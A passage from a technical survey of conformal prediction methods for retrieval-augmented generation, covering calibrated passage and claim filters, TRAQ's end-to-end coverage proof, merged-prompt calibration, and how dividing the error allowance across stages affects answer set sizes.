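Jenkins and Cardei also replaced their inference model with a weaker one that had not been trained on fact-checking data. The average supporting set grew from 3.26 to 6.71 passages. Coverage was 0.877 and averaged 0.873 over five draws of the data, which is too far below 0.90 to be explained by chance with 2,000 calibration claims. The guarantee holds for any scorer, so the shortfall probably comes from the data. The calibration claims came from VitaminC's training split and the test claims from its validation split, and the two splits may not be exchangeable.

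The weaker model had a much larger effect on verdicts, reducing accuracy from 0.898 to 0.516. The system calls a claim supported or refuted according to which set contains passages. If both do, the side with the strongest passage wins, and if neither does, the system abstains. The 0.898 comes from one draw, and the average over five was 0.874. Both figures also exclude claims with evidence on both sides, which leaves 804 claims, of which 803 are supported. A program that always answered "supported" would score 99.9%. The fall therefore shows how often the weaker model failed to recognise a supported claim, and gives almost no information about refuted ones. It still shows that coverage can stay near its target while verdicts based on the same scores become unreliable.

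Averaging several relevance scores can improve scoring without a larger model. Huang and colleagues give a language model labelled examples of relevant text, choose the examples in four different ways, and average the four resulting scores. Averaging helps when the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose one scorer gives two relevant sentences 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.8, where higher means more relevant. A guarantee of keeping both sentences depends on the lower score, which is 0.3 for the first scorer and 0.4 for the second. The averages are 0.65 and 0.55, so the lower score is now 0.55 and the calibrated cutoff can usually be stricter. If both scorers had given their lower score to the same sentence, the lower average could not have exceeded the higher of those two scores.

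The averaging happens before calibration, so the 1 − α guarantee still holds, whereas a majority vote among finished sets guarantees only 1 − 2α. Across seven tasks, the averaged scorer kept less text than hand-written prompts at the same coverage, with reductions of up to about half. Each task needed 150 to 440 labelled examples.

Strong scorers are slow to run on every candidate, so Fisch and colleagues first discard clear misfits with a fast keyword score and run a neural model on the rest. Because the errors of two filters can add up, they convert each score to a p-value, roughly the share of calibration scores that are at least as bad, and correct for the number of tests. On FEVER at a 90% target, this chain kept 3.8 sentences, compared with 4.0 for the neural model alone, and needed 73% of the p-value computations.

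### Guarantees counted per passage

Chakraborty and colleagues calibrate an event that is neither "at least one" nor "all". They pool the relevant snippets from all the calibration queries and choose a threshold so that

P(snippet is kept | snippet is relevant) ≥ 1 − α.

This average gives more weight to queries with more relevant snippets. If one query has 91 relevant snippets and nine others have one each, a filter that keeps the 91 and drops the other nine retains 91% of the relevant snippets but leaves nine of the ten queries with none. Snippets on the same topic also tend to have similar scores, so the 1,440 NeuCLIR snippets in the calibration data carry less information than 1,440 independent examples would.

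The study compared two scorers, an embedding model and GPT-4o, which rated each snippet's relevance between 0 and 1. Llama 3.3 70B labeled the snippets for relevance and wrote the answers, and people reviewed a tenth of the labels. Both scorers met the target coverage on NeuCLIR and on a second collection, RAGTIME. The study then used F1 to score the NeuCLIR answers against facts listed by human assessors. Without filtering, F1 was 0.69. At α = 0.05, the embedding filter removed 22% of the text and reached 0.72, while the GPT-4o filter removed 46.5% and reached 0.71. At α = 0.20, both removed more than half and scored 0.68, which was not significantly different from no filtering. The gains in F1 are small, but the filters removed much of the text with no apparent loss in answer quality.

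In the study, an uncalibrated cosine cutoff of 0.50 removed 35% of the text and kept 76% of relevant snippets on average across queries, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The calibrated embedding filter at α = 0.10 also removed 35% but reportedly kept 90%. If both used the same embeddings, the two cutoffs are almost the same, so calibration cannot explain the difference. Most likely, the 76% is an average over queries and the 90% is calculated over all snippets pooled together. In that case, the average query lost about a quarter of its relevant snippets even though the 90% guarantee was valid.

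*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* calibrates the same kind of per-passage event, within the ten passages that a keyword retriever returns. Its experiments cover Natural Questions and 12 other datasets at α = 0.10. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) generated the answers, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they were consistent. These are six of the 13 results, in percent.

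| Dataset | Questions with at least one passage kept | Consistent answers, no filter | Consistent answers, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 93.7 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| CUAD | 94.8 | 51.6 | 57.1 |
| Natural Questions | 91.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| eManual | 82.7 | 78.4 | 69.2 |
| FinQA | 75.8 | 59.7 | 49.5 |
| TAT-QA | 61.4 | 65.3 | 49.7 |

The study's abstract reports an improvement of up to 6%. Across all 13 datasets, filtering helped by 4 to 6.5 points on five, made little difference on five, and hurt by 9 to 16 points on three. The unweighted average is a loss of 0.4 points.

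On TAT-QA, a set of financial questions, the retriever often failed to place the correct passage in its top ten, and the filter kept either all ten passages or none. It removed every passage for 38.6% of the questions, leaving the generator to answer from memory. The study attributes this to broken exchangeability, since correct passages that never reach the top ten contribute no calibration score, and concludes that its guarantee does not hold in general. Put more simply, the guarantee covers only the correct passages that reach the top ten. Giving the missing ones an infinite score would probably have shown before deployment that 90% could not be achieved on TAT-QA.

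The study recommends checking that the share of questions with at least one kept passage is near 1 − α. That share is not coverage, because an incorrect passage can also clear the threshold. A low share is a good reason to distrust the filter, but a share near 1 − α is only weak evidence that the filter works.

### From kept passages to correct answers

Suppose a builder has a valid guarantee that the pipeline keeps a relevant passage for at least 90% of questions. Let w be the probability that the answer is wrong given that a relevant passage was kept. Splitting the questions by whether the pipeline kept one gives

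P(wrong) = w × P(relevant kept) + P(wrong | none kept) × P(none kept)

≤ 1 − (1 − α)(1 − w).

The calibration controls α but not w. If w is 20%, up to 28% of answers can be wrong. If nobody has measured w, it could be as high as 1, so the passage guarantee puts no limit on the share of wrong answers.

Rouzrokh and colleagues recognise this gap. When sources conflict, as in the coronavirus example, a good passage set contains both sides, but the generator still has to notice the disagreement and report it.

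w also depends on the other passages in the set, so a builder has to measure it with the sets that the pipeline really produces. Testing the generator on the relevant passage alone would probably make it look too good. Lowering α makes a missing passage rarer, but adds irrelevant text that can raise w. The NeuCLIR results fit this pattern, since answers scored 0.72 with the filter at α = 0.05 and 0.69 with every snippet left in. A stricter passage guarantee can therefore produce worse answers.

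Even with a retriever that never missed, the pipeline would have an error rate of w. If w is higher than the user will accept, no passage threshold can fix it, and the builder has to improve the generator, return several answers or let the system decline some questions.

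## Calibrating the answers and joining them to retrieval

A passage guarantee leaves the generator's errors uncontrolled, so TRAQ, the method of Li and colleagues, calibrates the generator as well.

### How TRAQ builds an answer set

The builder first divides the allowed error α into α_R for the retriever and α_G for the generator. TRAQ searches for the division that gives the smallest sets, but the guarantee holds for any division fixed before calibration. Calibration has five steps.

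1. For each calibration question, record the similarity between the question and its relevant passage. Compute the passage threshold from these scores at error α_R.
2. Give the generator each question with its relevant passage and no other, and sample 30 answers. A temperature of 1.0 lets the samples differ from one another.
3. Put two answers in the same cluster if their Rouge score is above 0.7, or if a natural language inference model judges that each entails the other.
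4. Take the share of the 30 samples in a cluster as the model's confidence in that answer. A cluster of 24 has confidence 0.8.
5. For each question, record the confidence of the cluster that matches the reference answer. Compute the answer threshold at error α_G, with negative confidence as the nonconformity score.

A new question then goes through three more.

6. Take the top 20 passages and keep those that pass the passage threshold.
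7. For each kept passage, give the generator the question with that passage alone. Sample and cluster 30 answers as before, and keep the clusters that pass the answer threshold.
8. Return the union of the clusters kept for all the passages, after clustering once more to remove duplicates.

With 300 calibration questions and α_G = 0.05, the answer threshold is at rank 286, so the correct cluster may fall short of the threshold for 14 of them. If two clusters match the reference in step 5, the builder can record the larger one, which gives a stricter threshold and keeps the guarantee of at least one correct answer.

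Because TRAQ counts samples, it needs no access to the model's internal probabilities, which GPT-3.5 did not expose.

The clustering rule can merge different answers when they are long. "James Mason starred with Judy Garland in A Star Is Born" and the same sentence with James Stewart share ten of their eleven words, so a word-overlap rule puts them in one cluster although they name different men. The TRAQ prompt asks for short answers, which makes such mergers rarer. Word overlap can also put an abbreviation and its full form in separate clusters, which makes each form of a correct answer look less certain than it should.

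### A worked example

The question about Judy Garland's co-star serves again as an example, with invented numbers. The passage threshold is a similarity of 75, and three passages meet it. The answer threshold is a confidence of 0.20, or 6 samples out of 30.

| Passage | Similarity | Clusters among the 30 samples | Clusters kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on the 1976 remake | 82 | Gary Busey 15, Barbra Streisand 9, Kris Kristofferson 4, James Mason 2 | Busey, Streisand |
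| Cast list of the 1954 film | 79 | James Mason 24, Jack Carson 4, Judy Garland 2 | Mason |
| Biography of Judy Garland | 76 | James Mason 11, Sid Luft 10, Judy Garland 6, Mickey Rooney 3 | Mason, Luft, Garland |

The answer set is Busey, Streisand, Mason, Luft and Garland. Mason came from two passages, and the last clustering step counts him once.

The guarantee requires only that the pipeline keep the cast list, which is the relevant passage, and that at least six of the samples drawn from it name Mason. The other two passages add four wrong names to the set, but they cannot remove Mason, because a union never drops an answer. If the retriever had scored the cast list at 74, the pipeline would have dropped it, but the biography would still have supplied Mason. The proof does not count such cases toward the guarantee.

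### The end-to-end proof

Let p\* be the relevant passage for a random new question. Define three events:

- M_R: the passage set leaves out p\*.
- M_G: the answers kept for p\* include no correct one.
- F: the final answer set includes no correct answer.

The proof then has six lines.

1. P(M_R) ≤ α_R, by the conformal guarantee for the retriever.
2. P(M_G) ≤ α_G, by the conformal guarantee for the generator.
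3. If neither M_R nor M_G happens, the pipeline keeps p\*, and the answers kept for p\* include a correct one. The final set contains the answers from every kept passage, so F does not happen.
4. F can therefore happen only if M_R or M_G does, so P(F) ≤ P(M_R or M_G).
5. P(M_R or M_G) = P(M_R) + P(M_G) − P(both) ≤ P(M_R) + P(M_G). This is the union bound.
6. So P(F) ≤ α_R + α_G = α.

Removing duplicates at the end does not affect the argument, since a duplicate has the same meaning as an answer that stays.

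The PAC version applies the union bound a second time. Each stage gets confidence 1 − δ/2, so the chance that either calibration fails is at most δ. Both thresholds become looser as a result. With 300 questions, α_R = α_G = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, each stage may miss at most 8 calibration questions, compared with 14 in the marginal version.

### What the proof needs

Line 5 holds however the failures of the two stages overlap, so the proof does not require those failures to be independent. One set of calibration questions can therefore supply both thresholds.

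The proof needs lines 1 and 2 to describe the same population of questions. Suppose a medical help desk calibrates its retriever on all its questions but its generator only on questions about common drugs, which make up 80% of the traffic. The generator misses 5% of those, as calibrated, but 30% of questions about rare drugs. The generator's overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. Adding the retriever's 5% gives a bound of 15%, although the desk set both stages to 5%.

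Li and colleagues state the guarantees for the two stages over differently named distributions, but their proof adds the guarantees as if the distributions were the same. This does no harm in their experiments because both thresholds come from one pool of questions that meet both eligibility conditions. A builder who calibrates one stage on a public retrieval dataset and the other on in-house questions can't rely on the combined guarantee.

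### Coverage in the experiments

Li and colleagues tested TRAQ on Natural Questions (real search queries), TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD-1 (reading comprehension) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). They ran GPT-3.5 on all four and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on the first three. They used 300 questions from each dataset for calibration, 300 for choosing the division of error and 400 for testing. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds, at targets from 50% to 90%.

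They report two coverage rates for the whole pipeline. The rate that counts only the relevant passage met the target on average across seeds. The rate that counts the full union was above the target most of the time, even for the marginal version. Coverage also held on average when they clustered SQuAD-1 answers with a different method, and when they added two worked examples to the prompt for Natural Questions. With 400 test questions, the standard error at 90% coverage is 1.5 percentage points, so a single seed slightly below target is not evidence against the theorem.

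The rate for the relevant passage is the product of the two stages' coverage rates. This equals the chance that both stages succeed only if they are independent, which the theorem does not assume. At a 90% target, the product overstates the joint rate by at most 0.25 points, because two stages at 95% give a product of 90.25% and a worst case of 90%. At a 50% target with 75% per stage, the product is 56.25%, but the joint rate could be as low as 50%. Counting the questions on which both stages succeeded would have tested the proof more directly.

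Comparing the two rates is still useful because it shows that the other passages supplied correct answers. The surplus over the target may come from the generator's memory or from unlabelled passages that contain the answer. Chance matches probably contribute too, since a union of many answers is more likely to include one that shares enough words with the reference to pass the lenient Rouge rule.

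A builder shouldn't count on this surplus. On questions about a company's internal documents, the generator would not have learned the answers in training, so coverage could fall to the guaranteed level.

### Newer models

Both generators date from 2023, and no published work appears to repeat the TRAQ experiments with models from 2025 or 2026. The theorem applies to any generator, but the eligibility rate and the surplus depend on the model.

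Results in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) suggest that eligibility could be a problem. The paper compares six ways of building answer sets with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, at a 90% target. Five of the six had identical coverage on each dataset, with 81.1% of questions covered on TriviaQA, 66.7% on AmbigQA, 70.0% on OpenNQ and 93.5% on AmbigInst. Their sets averaged between 1.0 and 1.8 answers. Most likely, the model gave nearly the same answer every time it was sampled, so when that answer was wrong there was no correct alternative to include. If so, a better score would not help, and fewer questions would meet TRAQ's condition on the generator.

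*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) is the closest test of a newer method on retrieval. It studies systems that may retrieve several times before answering, gives each round its own share of the allowed error, and reports reaching the target coverage on both single-step and multi-step questions. This extends TRAQ's idea to more stages, but the paper does not repeat TRAQ's experiments.

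### Putting all the passages in one prompt

TRAQ takes a lot of compute to run. Li and colleagues typically kept about 15 passages and sampled 30 answers for each, or about 450 answers per question. Most pipelines instead put all the kept passages into one prompt, as Chakraborty and colleagues do with their filtered snippets.

TRAQ calibrates the generator on relevant passages alone, and the resulting answer threshold gives no guarantee for a prompt that merges several passages. Suppose the builder puts the three passages from the worked example into one prompt, and 13 of the 30 samples name Streisand, 8 Busey, 5 Mason and 4 Luft. The threshold is six samples, so the answer set contains Streisand and Busey but omits Mason, the correct answer. Neither M_R nor M_G happened, because the pipeline kept the cast list and 24 samples named Mason when the prompt held the cast list alone.

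Line 3 of the proof fails here because it requires the final set to contain everything the generator would have produced from p\* alone, and a merged prompt does not preserve those answers. The merged prompt may also do better than the relevant passage alone, for example when two passages confirm each other. The calibration doesn't show whether merging helps or hurts, because it didn't include merged prompts.

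The solution is to calibrate the answers on the pipeline that users will get, in this order.

1. Divide the labelled questions into a passage split and an answer split, apart from any questions used for tuning.
2. Compute the passage threshold on the passage split. Then freeze it, along with the prompt, the order of the passages, the generator and the clustering rule.
3. Run the frozen pipeline on every question in the answer split. Retrieve, filter, merge the passages into one prompt, sample and cluster. Record the confidence of the correct cluster, or an infinite nonconformity score if no sample is correct.
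4. Compute the answer threshold from these scores, using the whole allowed error α.

Once the builder has frozen everything before the answer threshold, the pipeline treats the answer split and a new question the same way, so their scores are exchangeable. Ordinary split conformal prediction then produces a set that contains a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. Retrieval needs no separate share of α, because retrieval failures already appear in the scores.

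The two splits have to be separate. If both thresholds are computed from the same questions, each calibration question affects the passage threshold that filters its own passages, while a new question does not. The resulting bias is probably small with 300 questions, but the exchangeability argument no longer applies. TRAQ avoids this because its generator scores come from the relevant passage alone, so they do not depend on the passage threshold.

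| | Separate prompts (TRAQ) | One merged prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled per question, with 15 passages kept | 450 | 30 |
| Labels needed to calibrate the answers | Reference answer and relevant passage | Reference answer |
| Allowed error for the answer threshold | α − α_R | α |
| Effect of an irrelevant passage | Can add wrong answers to the set | Can push the correct answer out of the set |
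| If the builder changes the passage threshold | The answer threshold stays valid | The builder must repeat the answer calibration |

Under the merged design, the answer guarantee holds even if the passage threshold is bad or the builder just keeps the top five passages. A bad choice lowers the confidences and enlarges the answer sets. Nguyen and colleagues similarly calibrate the probabilities of the answer options in their multiple-choice benchmark and treat retrieval implicitly. If the builder also wants to promise that the prompt contains a relevant passage, the union bound applies again, and both promises hold together with probability at least 1 − α_R − α.

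### Filtering the claims in a long answer

Clustering whole answers works for names and dates but not for paragraphs, because 30 sampled paragraphs will rarely match on every detail. Conformal-RAG, the claim filter Feng and colleagues presented at SIGIR 2025, needs only one generated answer.

A language model first splits the answer into separate factual claims. Each claim c gets a score based on the retrieved documents d and the question q:

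R(c) = max over d of [sim(q, d) × sim(c, d)],

where sim is the cosine similarity between embeddings, and negative scores become zero. A claim scores high if some retrieved document is close to both the question and the claim.

Calibration uses a language model's label for each claim, factual or false. The calibration score of an answer is the lowest threshold above which all its remaining claims are factual, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or zero if it has none. Suppose an answer about the 1954 film makes these claims:

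| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| James Mason co-starred | 0.58 | factual |
| George Cukor directed it | 0.49 | factual |
| Garland won an Oscar for it | 0.44 | false |
| Warner Bros. released it | 0.31 | factual |

The calibration score is 0.44. Any threshold that removes the Oscar claim also removes the true claim about Warner Bros.

The final threshold is the score at the usual conformal rank among these scores. A filtered answer contains a false claim only if its highest-scoring false claim exceeds the threshold, which happens with probability at most α by the rank argument. The filter should also remove claims that score exactly at the threshold, since a false one would otherwise stay in the answer.

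Retrieval needs no separate error allowance because the calibration answers come from the whole pipeline, as in the merged design. If poor passages lead the generator to write false claims that score highly, the threshold rises. The guarantee also doesn't require the generator to be able to answer the question, since deleting every claim always counts as a success.

After filtering, a language model rewrites the remaining claims as connected prose. Calibration uses claims evaluated before this rewriting, so the guarantee does not cover errors the rewriting introduces.

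The score measures how close a claim is to the topic, not whether it is true. Feng and colleagues asked how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail, and one claim in the answer was that no source specifies an exact waiting time. The claim was true but scored 0.231, below the threshold of 0.257 for a 75% target. They count this as an advantage, because the claim did little to answer the question. Keeping a false claim is a more worrying error. The false claim that Streisand starred opposite Garland would probably score well, since it is close to both the question and the passages, and the calibration can remove such claims only by raising the threshold for all claims.

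### How much of the answer survives

Feng and colleagues compared Conformal-RAG with a baseline that filters claims in the same way but scores them by a language model's own confidence, without the retrieved text. They used GPT-4o and four datasets, with factuality targets from 60% to 95%. Both methods kept factuality at or above the target, and Conformal-RAG removed fewer claims on every dataset. Their main result is that Conformal-RAG retains up to 60% more high-quality claims on question-answering tasks, but they don't specify whether this is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. The gap was much larger on FActScore, a set of biographies. At an 85% target, Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of claims and the baseline removed 86.8%, so Conformal-RAG kept almost seven times as many.

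Part of that advantage comes from easy datasets. On several of them, Feng and colleagues found that lowering the target eventually had no effect, because the pipeline made almost no false claims to filter. They also calibrated a separate threshold for each topic group, and factuality was close to the target in all five groups of a medical dataset.

Results are less favourable for harder questions and smaller generators. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applies the same score to a pipeline that retrieves up to three times, rewriting its query each time. Without filtering, 56–76% of answers had only supported claims. Filtering raised this to 89–91% with a 90% target and 96–97% with a 95% target. But many answers were empty, and an empty answer counts as fully supported. The table gives percentages.

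| Generator and dataset | 90% target: answers not empty | Of those, fully supported | 95% target: answers not empty | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 61 | 87 | 22 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 67 | 84 | 32 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 63 | 85 | 51 | 94 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 52 | 84 | 11 | 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 32 | 74 | 10 | 72 |
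| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 78 | 90 | 48 | 95 |

With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions and a 95% target, users would get an answer to one question in ten, and more than a quarter of those answers would contain an unsupported claim. The guarantee still holds because its average includes the empty answers. Ensuring that 95% of the answers users see are fully supported requires a guarantee on accepted answers.

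The small samples probably exaggerate how many claims have to be removed. Rehman and Yeh had 60 questions per dataset and used half of them for calibration. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the conformal rank is 30, so the threshold is the score of the highest-scoring false claim in the calibration set. This guarantees 96.8% rather than 95%. A few hundred calibration questions would allow a lower threshold. The model that wrote the answers also judged whether the claims were supported, so the percentages depend on its judgement of its own work.

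A better scorer would let more claims through at the same target. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model with 184 million parameters to score claims by whether the reference text entails them. On FActScore, this matched or beat asking much larger language models how confident they were. They report that it took over 100 times less computation, but their estimates for a single pass give about 29 times less than gpt-oss-20b, the generator in that comparison. They gave every generator a reference text that contained the answer, so their results describe how the filter performs when retrieval is good.

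The filter threshold is valid only for the generator that produced the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B after calibrating once on claims written by GPT-4 and once on Qwen3-4B's own claims. With the GPT-4 claims, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems and at high targets. Some entailment scorers still met the target, but they removed many more true claims, and they did not meet it consistently when the generator was a small Llama or SmolLM2 model. A builder who upgrades the generator therefore has to run the calibration questions through the new pipeline and recompute the threshold.

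## Dividing the allowed error between stages and limiting set size

TRAQ's guarantee is the same for any division of the allowed error fixed before calibration, but the division affects how many answers the user has to read.

### The arithmetic for several stages

If K stages each succeed on a share 1 − α of questions and fail independently, they all succeed on a share (1 − α)^K. Three stages at 90% give 72.9%, and six give 53.1%. Kotte extended the news pipeline to six stages, using synthetic scores derived from the real ones, and found that joint coverage fell from about 90% to about 53%. The worst case is when the stages always fail on different questions. Six stages at 90% would then all succeed on only 40%.

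The union bound keeps the overall failure rate at or below α if the stages' allowed error rates add up to α. The simplest choice is to give each of the K stages α/K. With two stages and α = 0.10, each gets 0.05. For 300 calibration questions, this raises the threshold rank from ⌈301 × 0.90⌉ = 271 to ⌈301 × 0.95⌉ = 286, so each stage may miss 14 calibration questions instead of 29.

| Stages | Joint success if each covers 90% independently | Allowance per stage for 90% overall | Threshold rank of 300, marginal | Threshold rank of 300, PAC with δ = 0.10 |
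|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 271 | 278 |
| 2 | 81% | 5% | 286 | 292 |
| 3 | 72.9% | 3.3% | 291 | 296 |
| 6 | 53.1% | 1.7% | 296 | 300 |

A stage's threshold is finite only if its allowance is at least 1/(n + 1), because otherwise the rank exceeds n. With 300 questions this minimum is 1/301, or about 0.33%, so a total of 10% can be divided equally among at most 30 stages. With 50 questions the minimum is almost 2%, which limits an equal division to five stages. An uneven division that gives the retriever 9% and the generator 1% requires at least 99 questions.

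For a PAC guarantee, Li and colleagues also give each stage half of δ. At α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, each stage needs at least 59 calibration questions for a finite threshold, compared with 19 for the marginal version. Dividing δ unevenly doesn't help much. Giving one stage 0.09 and the other 0.01 changes the permitted misses from 8 and 8 to 9 and 6. With six stages, each stage's PAC threshold is the worst of the 300 calibration scores, so one badly scored example determines how much the stage keeps.

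### How loose the union bound is

The union bound counts a question twice if both stages fail on it, so it can overstate the combined error. Jenkins and Cardei measured this on the 1,196 test claims that had both supporting and refuting evidence. With 5% error allowed on each side, the bound guarantees that both sets succeed for at least 90% of claims, and the actual rate was 92.1%. With 20% allowed on each side, the guarantee was 60% and the actual rate was 69.4%. At every level they tested, the joint success rate was within half a percentage point of the product of the two separate rates, so the failures were close to independent.

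Very little of that gap came from the union bound. In the test with 5% allowed on each side, each set succeeded for 96.0% of these claims. The two failure rates add up to 8.0%, and at least one set failed for 7.9% of the claims. Double counting therefore accounts for about a tenth of a point, and the other two points arose because each set failed less often than the 5% allowed. With 20% allowed on each side, double counting accounts for roughly three points.

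If two stages each failed on 5% of questions and their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of questions. A builder who knew the failures were independent could allow each stage an error of 1 − √0.9, or 5.13%, and keep the total error within 10%. With 300 calibration questions, however, the rank is still 286, so the thresholds would stay the same. The ranks for three and six stages do not change either.

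The product rule can hold without independence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* for chains of reasoning steps in which each step's error rate applies only to cases where all the earlier steps were correct. In a RAG pipeline, this would mean calibrating the generator on questions whose relevant passage had passed the retriever's threshold. Even for long chains, the product rule allows only slightly more error per step than simple division. For 100 steps and a total failure rate of 10%, the limit per step is 0.105% instead of 0.100%.

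The union bound wastes much more when the stages fail on the same questions. If the retriever and generator each fail on 5% of questions, and those are the same questions, the pipeline fails on 5%, half of what the bound allows for. Something similar probably happened in the news pipeline, where failures clustered in the hardest sentences and an equal three-way division reached 93.4% coverage against a target of 90%. A builder can check by counting the tuning questions on which both stages fail. If there are many, calibrating the whole pipeline at once, instead of dividing the error, may give smaller sets.

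### Why answer sets grow

In the worked example of the previous section, an answer needed 6 of 30 samples to enter the set, which contained Busey, Streisand, Mason, Luft and Garland. If a stricter target lowers that requirement to 3 samples, Kris Kristofferson, Jack Carson and Mickey Rooney also qualify, and the set grows to eight names. If the passage threshold also loosens enough to admit an article on the 2018 remake, from which the generator names Lady Gaga and Bradley Cooper, the set grows to ten names, only one of which is the co-star the user asked about.

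The two effects multiply because the number of answers before removing duplicates is the number of kept passages times the number of answers kept for each. Removing duplicates helps less than one might expect because, although a correct answer tends to recur across passages, wrong answers tend to differ from one passage to another.

Irrelevant passages contribute most of the wrong answers, and the answer threshold can't be relied on to exclude them because TRAQ computes it only from relevant passages. When a passage is about the wrong film, the generator may give the same wrong name in 24 of 30 samples, and no usable threshold would exclude that name. When a passage has no useful information, the generator may spread its samples over many answers, and a low threshold lets several of them through. A PAC guarantee adds to these problems because it loosens both thresholds further.

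In TRAQ's actual output for this question, an equal split of the allowed error gave a set of seven names, and a tuned split gave five. The tuned set dropped Gary Busey and Bradley Cooper, who starred in other versions of the film. Both sets included James Mason.

### Set sizes in the TRAQ experiments

The table gives the average number of answer clusters per question when Li and colleagues divided the allowed error equally. All figures are averages over five random seeds.

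| Generator and dataset | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 90% with PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, BioASQ | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 23.6 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| GPT-3.5, SQuAD-1 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 25.9 |
| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 25.0 |
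| Llama-2, TriviaQA | 4.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 19.1 | 122.6 | 157.2 |
| Llama-2, SQuAD-1 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 11.4 | 18.0 | 23.7 |

On the biomedical questions, going from 50% to 90% coverage raised the average set size from 2.4 answers to 10.3, and the PAC version raised it to 21.3. In six of the seven rows, going from 80% to 90% coverage multiplied the set size by 1.5 to 2.1. A doctor might be willing to check five candidate answers, but 21 may be too many.

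The exception is TriviaQA with Llama-2, where the same step raised the average from 19.1 to 122.6. Li and colleagues attribute the large sets to the wide variation in the model's confidence in correct answers, which lowered the answer threshold. The jump probably occurs because TRAQ measures confidence by counting samples out of 30. The lowest possible threshold is therefore one sample, and the pipeline then keeps every answer the model gave, even those it gave only once. With an allowance of 5%, this happens if the correct answer appeared only once for 15 or more of the 300 calibration questions. Those questions are in the calibration set because TRAQ's eligibility rule requires only one correct answer in 30 samples.

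If so, the average depends on which side of the jump each calibration set falls. The PAC version at 80% fits this account. It averaged 71.3 answers with a standard deviation of 60.7 across five seeds, as expected if some seeds gave sets of about 20 and others gave well over 100. A builder who sees such set sizes should check the answer threshold. If it is 1/30, the generator's confidence no longer filters anything, and the best fix is probably a better generator or a lower target.

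### Tuning the division

Li and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation to find a better division than an equal one. This search method suits settings that take a lot of computation to test. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts the result for each untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and the search uses both to choose what to try next. Each trial in TRAQ has four steps.

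1. Propose values for α_R and α_G and rescale them so that they add up to α.
2. Compute the two thresholds on a tuning set of 300 questions.
3. Build the answer sets for the same questions and average the number of clusters.
4. Update the Gaussian process with the result.

After a fixed number of trials, the builder picks the division that gave the smallest sets and computes the final thresholds on 300 questions not used for tuning. Reusing the tuning questions in steps 2 and 3 does no harm, because only the division is kept from tuning.

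The builder may not need an elaborate search to divide the allowed error. A stage that may miss k of its 300 calibration questions has a guaranteed miss rate of at most (k + 1)/301. At α = 0.10, the two stages can therefore miss 28 questions between them, which can be divided in only 29 ways, from 0 and 28 to 28 and 0. Once the builder has sampled answers for the tuning questions, it is easy to try all 29 divisions, because each one only requires applying new thresholds to the stored results.

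Another option is to keep all 20 passages and give the generator the whole 10% error allowance. TRAQ's guarantee already assumes that the relevant passage is in the top 20, so a retriever that discards nothing needs no allowance. Each passage would then contribute fewer answers, but every irrelevant passage would be included. Only a trial on the tuning set can show which effect is larger.

Li and colleagues report that tuning how the allowed error is divided between stages reduced set size by 16.2% on average at the 80% and 90% targets (18.1% for GPT-3.5 and 14.2% for Llama-2). The table shows the average set size with an equal division and then a tuned one.

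| Generator and dataset | 80% | 90% | 90% with PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, BioASQ | 5.0 → 4.4 | 10.3 → 8.9 | 21.3 → 16.3 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 6.4 → 6.1 | 12.2 → 10.3 | 23.6 → 16.7 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 3.8 → 3.7 | 5.8 → 5.9 | 7.8 → 7.2 |
| GPT-3.5, SQuAD-1 | 8.2 → 6.2 | 14.1 → 12.6 | 25.9 → 21.3 |
| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 10.7 → 10.6 | 15.6 → 14.2 | 25.0 → 21.5 |
| Llama-2, TriviaQA | 19.1 → 15.1 | 122.6 → 117.9 | 157.2 → 145.2 |
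| Llama-2, SQuAD-1 | 11.4 → 9.5 | 18.0 → 15.1 | 23.7 → 21.9 |

Tuning reduced the size of PAC sets by about 18% and marginal sets by about 11%, averaging the percentage changes at the two targets. It barely changed set sizes for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where the marginal sets went from 3.8 to 3.7 at the 80% target and from 5.8 to 5.9 at 90%. At targets of 50% to 70%, tuning made little difference on most datasets, probably because the sets were already small and allowing a few more or fewer misses hardly moved the thresholds.

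Results also varied a lot between seeds. For the biomedical questions at 90%, the standard deviation was 2.0 answers for the tuned sets and 1.1 for the equal division, while the averages differed by only 1.4. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence, but tuning gave smaller sets in 26 of the 28 comparisons at 80% and 90%, so the effect is real, though modest. For TriviaQA, tuning reduced the set from 122.6 answers to 117.9, which is no more usable.

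### Why tuning needs its own questions

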